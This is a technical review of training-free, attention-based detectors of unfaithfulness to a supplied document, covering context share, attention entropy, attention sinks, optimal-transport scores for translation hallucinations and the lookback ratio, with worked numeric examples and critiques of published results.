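# Attention statistics as training-free detectors of unfaithfulness to a supplied document

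## What counts as unfaithfulness to a document, and what attention weights record

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from the user's prompt and the text it has already written. The prompt often contains a document. In summarization, the user wants a shorter version of that document. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can draw on them as well as on what it learned in training. In both settings, the model can write things that the document does not support, even when the prompt contains the right passage.

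One way to detect unfaithfulness is to ask a second model whether the document supports the output. Another is to sample several answers to the same prompt and check whether they agree. Examining the attention weights takes less computation. These are numbers inside the model that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. Attention-based detectors reduce the weights to one or two statistics, chiefly how much of the attention falls on the document and how widely it spreads. Whether such statistics also detect false statements that a model makes from memory, with no document in the prompt, is a separate question.

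### Faithful and true

The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes faithfulness, which is consistency with the supplied source, from factuality, which is agreement with world knowledge. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives an example in which a passage in the prompt says Google was founded in 2001, but the model answers 1998, the correct year. That answer is factual but unfaithful to the passage. An answer of 2001 would have been faithful, though wrong.

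A *contextual hallucination* is output that contradicts the document in the prompt or has no support in it. A *closed-book factual error* is a false statement that the model makes from its stored knowledge, with no document supplied. The answer 1998 is a contextual hallucination but contains no factual error. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses "contextual hallucination" slightly more narrowly, for cases where the prompt holds the correct facts and the model still gets them wrong. The founding-date example would fall outside that definition because the passage itself is wrong.

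Most unfaithful output seems to be false as well, at least where someone has counted. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had three annotators judge five one-sentence summaries for each of 500 BBC articles, where one of the five was the journalist's own. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinated material. Most of this was detail absent from the article, and over 90% of that added detail was wrong. The pretrained systems had the highest proportion of true additions, so the figure may well be different for today's models, which encode far more knowledge.

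The literature also divides hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but uses these terms in two ways. Maynez and colleagues define both relative to the source document. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material in the document, as when a summary turns a mayoral candidate into a former mayor, and an extrinsic one brings in material from outside. Hajji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts or oversteps the input, and extrinsic if it lacks support in the model's *training data*. They credit the 2022 survey with this scheme, but the training-data sense comes from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that redefined the older terms. An invented date in a summary is therefore extrinsic under the older definitions and intrinsic under the newer ones. Both usages continue in 2026. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from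 Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, uses "extrinsic" to mean "unsupported by the input", while Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, follow *HalluLens*.

Even the newer sense of "extrinsic" hallucination excludes some closed-book factual errors. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 might answer "Tokyo" when asked in late 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place. This is a closed-book factual error, but Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination, because it agrees with the model's training data.

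### How a head turns scores into weights

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is a stack of layers, and each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 has 32 layers of 32 heads, so 1,024 heads in all. From every token a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To process the token at some position, the head multiplies that token's query with the key of each token it may read. In a model that generates text, those are the token itself and all the tokens before it. Dividing each product by the square root of the vectors' length gives a score $z_j$ for every readable token $j$. A function known as softmax then converts the scores into weights:

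$$a_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{z_k}}$$

where $T$ is the number of readable tokens. Exponentials are always positive, and every weight has the same denominator, which is the sum of all the numerators. So the weights are positive and add up to 1. The head's output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

Suppose an attention head can read six tokens, four from a document and two that the model has already written. The document tokens score 1.39, 0.69, 0 and 0, and the written tokens score 0 each. The exponentials of these scores are 4, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 10, so the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Because the weights always sum to 1, raising the weight on one token lowers the weight on the rest.

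The model computes the attention weights at each step before it picks that step's token, so the weights would be the same whichever token it picked. This matters when scoring single tokens. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes each token by the weights of the *following* step, when the token has become part of the input.

### Context share and attention entropy

The context share of a head is the part of its budget that falls on the document. Writing $D$ for the set of document positions,

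$$C = \sum_{j \in D} a_j$$

which in the example is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8. Attention entropy measures spread:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_j \ln a_j$$

The weight of 0.4 contributes 0.37, the weight of 0.2 contributes 0.32, and the four weights of 0.1 contribute 0.23 each, for a total of 1.61 nats, the unit used with the natural logarithm. Some authors use base 2 and would report the same spread as 2.32 bits.

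Context share and entropy can change separately, because entropy measures how spread out the attention is, regardless of which tokens receive it. A head that puts all its attention on one document token has a context share of 1 and an entropy of 0. If it spreads its attention evenly over the whole document, the share stays at 1 but the entropy becomes large.

Entropy also depends on length. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $T$ tokens, each weight is $1/T$ and contributes $(1/T)\ln T$, so the entropy is $\ln T$. This is the maximum, because the shortfall $\ln T - H$ equals $\sum_j a_j \ln(T a_j)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even spread, which is never negative. The maximum rises by 0.69 nats with each doubling of length, for example from 4.61 at 100 tokens to 5.30 at 200.

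The floor rises too. *LM-Infinite* (2023) contains a short proof for scores that all lie between $-B$ and $B$. Substituting the softmax formula into the definition of entropy gives

$$H = \ln \sum_{j} e^{z_j} - \sum_j a_j z_j \;\ge\; \ln\!\left(T e^{-B}\right) - B = \ln T - 2B$$

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) expresses the same tendency as a limit in which, with bounded scores, the ratio of the entropy to $\ln T$ approaches 1 as the text grows. The bound can be very loose at ordinary lengths. With $B = 5$, it guarantees nothing until $T$ exceeds about 22,000, so a head can stay sharply focused through a long document.

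This drift is a problem for a detector because longer outputs also tend to contain more errors. In RAGTruth, a collection of model responses that human annotators checked against the supplied documents, Agnimo and colleagues found that the hallucination rate of Llama-2-13B rose from 27% in the shortest fifth of responses to 85% in the longest. Any statistic that grows with length will look informative on such data. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, divide the entropy by its maximum, $\ln T$, which turns the 1.61 of the example into 0.90. This fixes the maximum at 1 for every length, but it overcorrects for focused heads. A head that always spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens has an entropy of 2.30 at any length, but its normalized entropy drops from 0.50 at 100 tokens to 0.43 at 200.

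Context share, by contrast, falls as the output grows. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 300-token document and the model's own output has a share of 0.75 after 100 written tokens and 0.5 after 300. To account for this, Matys and colleagues give their detector the passage's fraction of the total length as an extra input. The lookback ratio also adjusts for length, by comparing mean attention per document token with mean attention per written token. Both statistics also depend on what counts as the document. Some methods include the whole prompt, with its system instructions and the user's question, so a longer instruction changes the statistic even when the passage stays the same.

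### Attention sinks

In real heads, unlike the six-token example, a large part of the attention budget usually goes to tokens that carry almost no information. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They explain that a head's weights must add up to a fixed total, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and the first tokens of a text are convenient because every later token can attend to them. When they limited Llama-2-13B to the most recent 1,024 tokens, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose to 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it back down to 5.40. The meaning of those four tokens matters little, since replacing them with line breaks gave 5.60.

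Attention sinks are common and large. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token gets the highest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models, and that delimiters and other tokens with little meaning can also be sinks. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the first token received 46.7% of all attention in a 15-billion-parameter model, and 83% in one layer.

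Adding a start marker with a score of 3.40 before the six tokens shows how this affects the two statistics. The six tokens' scores stay the same. The marker's exponential is 30, which raises the sum to 40 and gives the marker a weight of 0.75.

| | No sink | Sink outside the counted span | Sink inside the counted span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context share | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Entropy over all readable tokens (nats) | 1.61 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

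The same head can have a context share of 0.20 or 0.95, depending on whether the detector counts the marker as context. If a sink of weight $s$ lies outside the span, the share is at most $1-s$. A sink lowers entropy whether it lies inside or outside the span, because entropy equals the entropy of the choice between sink and non-sink plus $(1-s)$ times the entropy among the remaining tokens. A drop in entropy may therefore mean that the head's weight is concentrated on the crucial word of the document, or on an uninformative token such as a line break.

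Sinks also occur in the text the model has written, where they lower the context share. In *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026) ranked the tokens of each head in a 3-billion-parameter Llama by the attention they received. The top token was almost always in the prompt and was typically the start marker, but the lower a token ranked, the more often it was in the answer. They also note that sinks often have short value vectors, so a token can hold most of the weight and still contribute little to the head's output.

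The sink's weight also varies from prompt to prompt. *AttnComp* (2025) reports that, in 16 heads from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attention to the first token was fairly stable across better- and worse-ranked search results but rose substantially when the context was randomly chosen documents. A low context share may therefore reflect a useless passage that the model is right to ignore.

One remedy is to renormalize. *Dynamic Attention-Guided Context Decoding for Mitigating Context Faithfulness Hallucinations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides each document token's weight by the total weight on the document. In the example, this gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, with or without the marker. But the renormalized weights always add up to 1, so they no longer show the context share. For that reason, Matys and colleagues don't renormalize and instead append the leftover weight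 as one extra entry.

Newer architectures also change what attention weights record. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, adding a small gate to each head's output, which lets the head contribute nothing, cut first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as replacing softmax attention with a fixed-size running state in 69 of its 93 layers. Those layers have no attention weights over tokens, so context share and entropy can be computed only for the other 24.

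### Scoring a detector, and how much labeling went into it

Detectors are usually compared by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For example, if three hallucinated outputs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two faithful ones score 0.5 and 0.3, the hallucinated output scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. Only the order of the scores matters, which is why nats and bits give the same result. The AUROC doesn't depend on an alarm threshold, so it can't show how many alarms will be false, which also depends on how rare hallucinations are. An AUROC also has to be compared with a baseline. For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.75 from the number of tokens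 in the response, better than any of the 46 uncertainty estimators they tried.

Published AUROCs are hard to compare without knowing how each study used labels. A score needs no labeled examples if its formula and direction are fixed beforehand. Aiersilan, for instance, averages the entropy of the last answer token's attention over the heads of a layer and takes high values as a sign of hallucination, reasoning that diffuse attention means unclear evidence. But the same study computes the score at the first, middle and last layer and reports the best of the three, and finding the best requires labels. Many "training-free" detectors likewise use a formula with no fitted parameters, but with heads, layers or settings that someone picked by looking at results. Choosing the direction afterwards also uses labels, since reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7.

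A fitted classifier is the furthest from a training-free method. Chuang and colleagues compute one number per head and feed all 1,024 to a logistic regression, which learns each one's weight and sign from labeled examples. Binkowski and colleagues test a score built from each token's attention to itself, both as a raw number and as input to a trained classifier, and they treat these as two different methods. A good result for the classifier shows that the information is somewhere in the heads, but not that a simple average would capture it.

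### The hypothesis

These detectors are based on the idea that attention weights show when a model stops using the document. Hajji and colleagues explain why for tasks where the answer must come from the source: if the model does not attend to the input while it produces a token, it is probably relying on what it learned in training, and the risk of hallucination rises. Context share should therefore be lower when the output is unfaithful. The prediction for entropy is less clear, because a head that no longer attends to the document could spread its weight across many other tokens or concentrate it on an attention sink.

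A model may answer unfaithfully without giving the context a low share of its attention. Huang and colleagues examined wrong answers to questions whose passage contained the right answer, and ranked possible first tokens by the probability the model gave them. The correct token ranked second to fourth in 43% of cases and in the top ten in 66%. Some of those tokens may have ranked high from memory alone. Still, it seems more likely that the model processed the passage but failed to use it in its answer than that it ignored the passage.

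Closed-book factual errors are even less like unfaithfulness to a document. The prompt contains no document, so the context share has no tokens to sum over. Entropy can still be computed, but if it separated true answers from false ones, neglect of a source could not be the explanation.

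## Translation models that ignore the source sentence, and why the same signal is weak for summaries

Researchers studying machine translation were the first to link hallucination to neglect of the source. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used the term for translations unconnected to the source text. They found signs of hallucination in the attention matrix, which holds the weight a model places on each source token at each step.

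Bérard, Calapodescu and Roux (2019), in *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task*, report that when their French–English system hallucinated, almost all the attention went to the marker that ends the source sentence, an attention sink. In one case, the system translated a remark about having found a champion as "I've never seen videos that SEXY !!!" Mismatched sentence pairs in the training data produced a similar attention matrix, so Bérard and colleagues filtered those data by the entropy of the attention weights and the proportion of French words that received little attention, choosing the cut-offs by inspection. Language and length filters had already cut the hallucinations on a test set from 46 to 10, and the attention filter removed the last 10.

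Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the pattern for training sentences rather than hallucinated outputs. They compared the 100 sentences that a German–English model had memorized most strongly with 100 random ones. Attention entropy averaged 1.85 for the memorized sentences and 2.70 for the random ones, and the last source token received 0.35 of the attention against 0.25. The memorized sentences, which had lower entropy on average, were also more prone to hallucination. Inserting a common word at the start of the source made the model hallucinate on 42 of them but only 2 of the random ones.

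Attention is only one way to measure how much a model uses the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, traced each prediction back through the whole network and divided it among the input tokens, so that the contributions of the source and of the words already written add up to 1. When they made the model continue from random opening words, the source's contribution dropped at every position. The remaining contribution was spread over many source tokens, with high entropy, whereas Bérard and colleagues saw attention concentrated on one token. The two experiments differ in more than the measure, but they show why a claim about "diffuse" or "concentrated" use of a source has to specify what was measured. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*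 (2023) objects that random openings produce only pseudo-hallucinations, which may differ from the hallucinations a model produces without such openings.

### Cross-attention

The translation models in these studies have an encoder, which reads the whole source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time. Some of the decoder's attention heads attend to the tokens already written. Others, the cross-attention heads, attend only to the encoder's output, which has one vector for each source token.

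The weights of a cross-attention head add up to 1 over the source alone. The head's context share is therefore always 1, even when the translation has nothing to do with the source, so a detector based on these heads has to measure which source tokens get the attention. Translation models always have a source sentence, so none of these experiments can test closed-book factual errors.

### From a matrix to one score

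Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, turned the odd attention maps into a general detector. Suppose the model writes $m$ tokens from a source of $n$ tokens. Averaging the cross-attention heads of the last decoder layer gives a matrix $\Omega$ with one row per written token and one column per source token. Averaging its rows then gives a single distribution over the source:

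$$\pi_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \Omega_{tj}$$

The detector measures how far $\pi$ lies from some reference distribution. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, as if both were piles of earth. The score *Wass-to-Unif* takes the even distribution, with $1/n$ on every token, as its reference and charges the same price for moving weight between any two tokens. The work then equals the amount of weight that has to move, which is half the L1 distance:

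$$s_{\text{unif}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|\pi_j - \frac{1}{n}\right|$$

A high score means that attention, averaged over the whole translation, was concentrated on a few source tokens, which is roughly equivalent to the averaged attention having low entropy.

For example, a source sentence might have four words and an end marker, and a faithful translation five tokens. At each step, the model puts 0.8 of its attention on a different source token and 0.05 on each of the others. Every source token then averages 0.2, so the score is 0. If the model instead hallucinates and puts 0.8 on the end marker at every step, the average is 0.05 on each word and 0.8 on the marker, so the score is ½(4 × 0.15 + 0.6) = 0.6. The entropy of each step is 0.78 nats in both cases, so the score separates them only by whether attention moves across the source.

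An even spread is an arbitrary standard, since attention is also uneven in good translations. *Wass-to-Data* instead compares $\pi$ with the attention of good translations by the same model. Guerreiro and colleagues collected 250,000 of these, choosing the ones that COMET, an automatic quality metric, rated highest. For each new translation, the method samples up to 1,000 of them that are within 10% of its length, computes the distance from $\pi$ to the attention of each, and averages the four smallest distances. Here the distance also depends on where the attention falls, because it increases with the number of positions the weight has to move.

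The table extends the example with a model whose attention stays on the first two words. The last column uses one good translation as the reference, with 0.15 of the attention on each word and 0.40 on the end marker.

| Translation | Averaged attention | Wass-to-Unif | Distance from the good translation (positions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus moves through the source | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |
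| Stuck on the end marker | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Stuck on the first two words | 0.40, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.45 |

Wass-to-Unif gives the end-marker case the highest score, and Wass-to-Data, which compares a translation with a good one, picks out the case stuck on two words. *Wass-Combo* uses both. If a translation's Wass-to-Unif score is higher than those of 99.9% of the good translations, Wass-Combo uses that score, rescaled to match Wass-to-Data. Otherwise it uses the Wass-to-Data score.

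None of the three scores uses a fitted classifier, and Wass-to-Unif doesn't need example translations either. The other two indirectly use human judgments, through COMET, and their performance depends on their settings. Guerreiro and colleagues tried four cut-offs for Wass-Combo on the annotated test data. The best, 99.9%, gave an AUROC of 0.872, while 99.99% gave 0.847.

### How well the scores detect hallucinated translations

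The test data come from the 3,415 annotated German–English translations introduced in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022). Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, explain that these were chosen from 1.8 million translations because at least one of ten existing detection methods flagged them as likely to be faulty. The sample therefore excludes hallucinations that all ten methods missed, and it includes only those correct translations that some method flagged.

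Guerreiro and colleagues counted 118 fully detached translations, in which nothing comes from the source. For example, a German sentence about opening the windows of a hotel room and admiring the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Another 90 are strongly detached, meaning a large part is unsupported, and 86 are oscillatory, meaning they repeat words or phrases by mistake. The remaining 3,121 consist of 2,048 correct translations and 1,073 with other errors.

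The table gives AUROCs from Guerreiro and colleagues. "Ignored source words" is the proportion of source tokens that receive less than 0.2 total attention across all steps, an idea from Bérard and colleagues. Sequence log-probability is the model's average confidence in its own tokens. ALTI+, like Voita and colleagues' method, estimates how much the source contributed to the output. CometKiwi, trained to rate translations, and LaBSE, trained to match sentences across languages, are separate models.

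| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored source words | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Sequence log-probability | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| ALTI+ | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Wass-to-Unif | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Wass-to-Data | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Wass-Combo | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| CometKiwi | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
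| LaBSE | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Almost any method, including plain log-probability, easily detects full detachment, so Wass-to-Unif's score of 0.96 is little evidence for the value of attention in particular. The gain from Wass-Combo comes mainly from oscillatory translations. Part of that gain is due to length, because repetition makes a translation unusually long for its source. When Guerreiro and colleagues drew the reference translations at random instead of matching them by length, the overall AUROC of Wass-to-Data fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

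False alarms are common when the detector has to find more than fully detached translations. With a threshold low enough to catch 90% of all hallucinations, Wass-Combo also flags 48% of the translations that are not hallucinations, and Wass-to-Unif flags 72%. When the threshold only has to catch 90% of fully detached translations, the false alarm rate for Wass-to-Unif is 3%.

Wass-Combo did not flag a few fully detached cases in which the model copied the German sentence. To copy a sentence, the model attends to each source token in turn, so its attention looks like that of a good translation. Wass-Combo also misses mild repetitions such as "in design and design".

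Guerreiro and colleagues repeated the test on Romanian–English and Nepali–English, counting a translation as a hallucination if at least two of three annotators had given it the lowest quality score. Wass-to-Unif reached 0.99 on Romanian, where almost all the hallucinations were fully detached. On Nepali, where most were oscillatory, Wass-to-Unif reached 0.81 and Wass-to-Data reached 0.90, but the Nepali data contained only 30 hallucinations.

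*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) reports a broader test, in which professional translators annotated one multilingual model's output in 18 translation directions. The best version of the attention detector performed close to chance on hallucinations. *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) lists the scores by direction on the same benchmark. The attention detector averages 0.53, compared with 0.75 for ALTI and 0.83 for a separate quality-estimation model.

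Dale and colleagues attribute the reversal to earlier studies having drawn conclusions from a single language pair. That can't fully explain it, because the attention detector scored only 0.65 on German–English, the pair on which it had originally done well. The benchmark also uses a different model, includes hallucinations as short as one or two words, and scores detectors on whether they rank errors by severity. ALTI's success suggests that the idea of detachment from the source holds up better on the benchmark than attention weights do as a measure of it, perhaps because attention sinks take much of the weight but contribute little to the output.

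### The same translations, layer by layer

Guerreiro and colleagues looked only at the last decoder layer. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, June 2026) examined all six layers of the same German–English model, on 3,414 of the translations. It also added a score called *routing consistency*, which is based on which source token gets the most attention at each step. The score is the negative entropy of how often each token came first, averaged over layers. In the five-token example, the model stuck on the end marker scores 0 and the model whose focus moves scores −ln 5, or −1.61.

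The table shows their AUROCs, with the 2022 result in the last row for comparison.

| Score | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wass-to-Unif, all layers | 0.937 | 0.629 | 0.568 |
| Wass-to-Unif, last layer | 0.750 | 0.461 | 0.374 |
| Routing consistency, all layers | 0.957 | 0.672 | 0.508 |
| Routing consistency, last layer | 0.881 | 0.572 | 0.414 |
| Wass-to-Data, all layers | 0.801 | 0.770 | 0.790 |
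| Wass-to-Unif as defined in 2022, last layer | 0.964 | 0.722 | 0.698 |

For fully detached translations, Wass-to-Unif is barely better than chance in the first layer (0.584), peaks in the third (0.946), stays above 0.93 through the fifth and then drops. In the last layer it falls below chance for the subtler types. Onyshchuk and colleagues explain this by noting that attention is most concentrated in that layer whether the translation is good or bad.

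The 2022 row casts doubt on this explanation. Guerreiro and colleagues got 0.72 and 0.70 from the same last layer of the same model, while Onyshchuk and colleagues got 0.46 and 0.37. The two studies group the labels somewhat differently, but the larger difference is in the formula. Guerreiro and colleagues average the attention over all steps before measuring its distance from uniform. Onyshchuk and colleagues measure the distance at each step and then average, and their distance also depends on the positions between which attention weight is moved.

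On the five-token example, the newer formula gives 1.2 positions for the faithful translation and 1.5 for the hallucinated one, although attention is equally peaked at every step of both. The scores differ only because the end marker is at the edge of the sentence, so its weight must move further to become uniform. The 2026 version of Wass-to-Unif therefore measures a mixture of how concentrated the attention is and how close it lies to either end of the sentence. It doesn't measure whether the focus moves, which the older version captures best. The below-chance results may come from this change of formula, so they don't show that last-layer attention is uninformative.

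Unlike the new Wass-to-Unif, routing consistency accounts for how attention moves between steps, which probably explains why it does better on detached translations. Measured directly, attention moved less in hallucinated translations, with an average distance of 0.082 between consecutive steps, compared with 0.124 in correct ones. Onyshchuk and colleagues also found that correct translations begin with an exploratory phase, roughly the first quarter of the output, in which attention shifts quickly around the source. Hallucinated translations lack this phase from the first step, so a detector could in principle flag them before they are complete.

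Routing consistency also has a problem with length, because its entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of steps. A three-word output will therefore look consistent whatever the model attends to. Onyshchuk and colleagues don't compare the score with a baseline that uses only output length. Their version of Wass-to-Data needs more labeling than the original, because its reference set consists of translations confirmed to be correct.

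The study is inconsistent about whether low or high attention concentration signals hallucination. Its description of the method treats low concentration, with attention spread evenly over the source, as a sign of possible hallucination. In its data, however, concentration is higher for hallucinated translations, averaging 0.296 compared with 0.249 for correct ones. Its later discussion likewise links hallucination to attention that is unusually far from uniform, as Guerreiro and colleagues had done. Studies of decoder-only models, which have no separate encoder, also disagree about the direction.

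### From translations to summaries

Onyshchuk and colleagues then applied their concentration score to AggreFact, a benchmark of summaries labelled for whether the article supports them. They used 558 CNN/DailyMail news summaries, which mostly reuse the article's wording, and 558 XSum summaries, which are one sentence long and rephrase the article heavily. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unfaithful summaries a detector catches and the share of faithful ones it passes, so guessing gives 50%.

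| Detector | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in T5-base | 57.2% | 57.6% | 57.4% |
| Attention in Flan-T5-large | 55.6% | 61.4% | 58.5% |
| MiniCheck (supervised) | 69.9% | 74.3% | 72.1% |

Attention scores about 15 points below MiniCheck, a model trained to judge whether a document supports a claim. Even attention's small margin over chance is uncertain, because Onyshchuk and colleagues chose the alarm threshold by trying values on the same summaries they report results for.

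It's possible to estimate how much this helps. With the best threshold, balanced accuracy equals $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+D)$, where $D$ is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the scores for faithful and unfaithful summaries. If the score is useless, the chance of finding a gap of at least $d$ is approximately

$$P(D \ge d) \approx e^{-2Nd^2}, \qquad N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups. About 90% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries are faithful, which leaves roughly 57 unfaithful ones against 501, so $N$ is about 51. A balanced accuracy of 57.2% requires $d = 0.144$, and the formula gives a probability of 0.12. A random score with a fully tuned threshold would thus do at least this well about one time in eight, and would average 54.4%. Choosing the direction of the score after seeing the labels would roughly double the odds. The XSum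 result would be much harder to get by luck if its labels are more evenly divided.

The detector may also have measured the wrong model's attention on AggreFact. In the translation experiments, the attention came from the model that had produced the errors, but on AggreFact it came from T5 models processing summaries that other systems may have written. Even if a model stops attending to the source when it makes something up, a second model processing the finished sentence may not show the same pattern.

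Onyshchuk and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to the attention features of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and tested it on XSum, where it scored 44.2%, below chance. Either the features carry little information, or the pattern associated with unfaithfulness in one dataset is associated with faithfulness in the other. In either case, no single rule would work for all summaries.

### Source detachment and content misuse

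Onyshchuk and colleagues explain the weak result by distinguishing two failures. In source detachment, which they call retrieval failure, the model largely stops attending to the relevant source text, for example when its attention settles on the end marker. In content misuse, the model attends to the right text but misstates it. A summarizer could attend to the sentence that names a candidate for mayor and still write "former mayor". A score computed from attention weights can detect source detachment but not content misuse, because the weights look normal when content is misused. They conclude that errors in summaries are mostly content misuse.

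The distinction is sound, since a model that copies German sentences reads the source closely and still produces a useless translation. But the experiments don't establish that content misuse is the main failure in summaries. Testing that would require knowing which passage of the article bears on each wrong word and whether the model that wrote the word attended to that passage. Onyshchuk and colleagues have only one label per summary and the attention of T5.

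Their main quantitative argument is that detection worsens from full detachment (AUROC 0.937) to strong detachment (0.629) to summaries (57.4%). But the figure for summaries is a balanced accuracy, which is on a different scale from AUROC. If the scores of faithful and unfaithful outputs were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.629 would correspond to a best balanced accuracy of about 59%. On that assumption, summaries are about as hard to classify as strongly detached translations, which do involve source detachment.

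They also cite Maynez and colleagues for the claim that summarization errors are mostly content misuse. That study did not examine attention, and the hallucinations it found were mostly added details, which a model could write without using the source. If anything, this finding supports source detachment as the explanation.

Averaging is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gap. A fully detached translation is wrong from beginning to end, whereas an unfaithful summary may contain a single wrong name. In the 2022 version of Wass-to-Unif, each of the $m$ output tokens supplies $1/m$ of the averaged attention, so one token can change the score by at most $1/m$. In a 20-token summary that is 0.05, even if the model ignored the article completely while writing the wrong word. The newer formula also averages over steps, which dilutes the signal in the same way. Dale and colleagues suggested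 in 2022 that dilution was a reason why ALTI+, which also averages over the output, did so much better on fully detached translations than on hallucinations in general. A score for each token would avoid the dilution. It would also help separate detached words from misused facts, because only the detached words would stand out from their neighbors.

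## The share of attention on the document compared with the text already written

In the decoder-only models behind chatbots, each head divides a fixed total of attention between the document and the text the model has already written, whereas a cross-attention head attends only to the input. The document's share of a decoder-only head's attention can fall when the model stops using the document, and a detector can track that share token by token.

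Chuang and colleagues introduced the lookback ratio in July 2024 as a measure of this balance that adjusts for length. Suppose the context has $N$ tokens, the model has already written $m$ tokens, and a head has context share $C$. If the rest of its attention goes to the written tokens, the head gives an average of $C/N$ to each context token and $(1-C)/m$ to each written one. The lookback ratio is

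$$LR = \frac{C/N}{C/N + (1-C)/m}$$

A value of 0.5 means that an average context token and an average written token get equal attention. For example, a head might put 60% of its attention on a 400-token document. After 20 written tokens, the averages are 0.0015 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.07. After 200 written tokens, the second average has dropped to 0.002 and the ratio is 0.43, although the context share has not changed. Rearranging the formula shows why:

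$$\frac{LR}{1-LR} = \frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{m}{N}$$

The adjustment fully corrects for output length when a head spreads its attention evenly over everything it can read. The head's context share falls as the output grows, but its lookback ratio stays at 0.5. If a head's context share stays fixed instead, the adjustment makes its lookback ratio drift as the output grows. Such heads may be common, because an attention sink at the start of the prompt can receive much of a head's attention at any output length. A classifier that uses lookback ratios can therefore detect a token's position in the answer as well as how much the model is using the document.

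Sinks also change the ratio's level. Chuang and colleagues count the whole prompt as context, including the start marker. In the earlier six-token example, adding a start marker raises the lookback ratio from 0.67 to 0.88. Leaving the marker out of both averages would keep the ratio at 0.67, because the marker reduces all the other weights by the same factor. Binkowski and colleagues show mathematically that earlier attention-based detectors depend implicitly on sinks. Context share depends on them because its average over an answer equals the sum of the average weights that the context tokens receive, and a single start marker can supply most of that sum.

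### Lookback Lens

The lookback ratio is training-free, but Lookback Lens, the detector that Chuang and colleagues built on it, is not. For each span of text, it averages the ratio of every head over the tokens in the span. With Llama-2-7B-Chat this gives 1,024 numbers, which go into a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{faithful}) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_{h=1}^{1024} w_h \,\overline{LR}_h + b\right)$$

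$\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The weights $w_h$ and the constant $b$ come from roughly 1,000 to 2,000 labeled examples.

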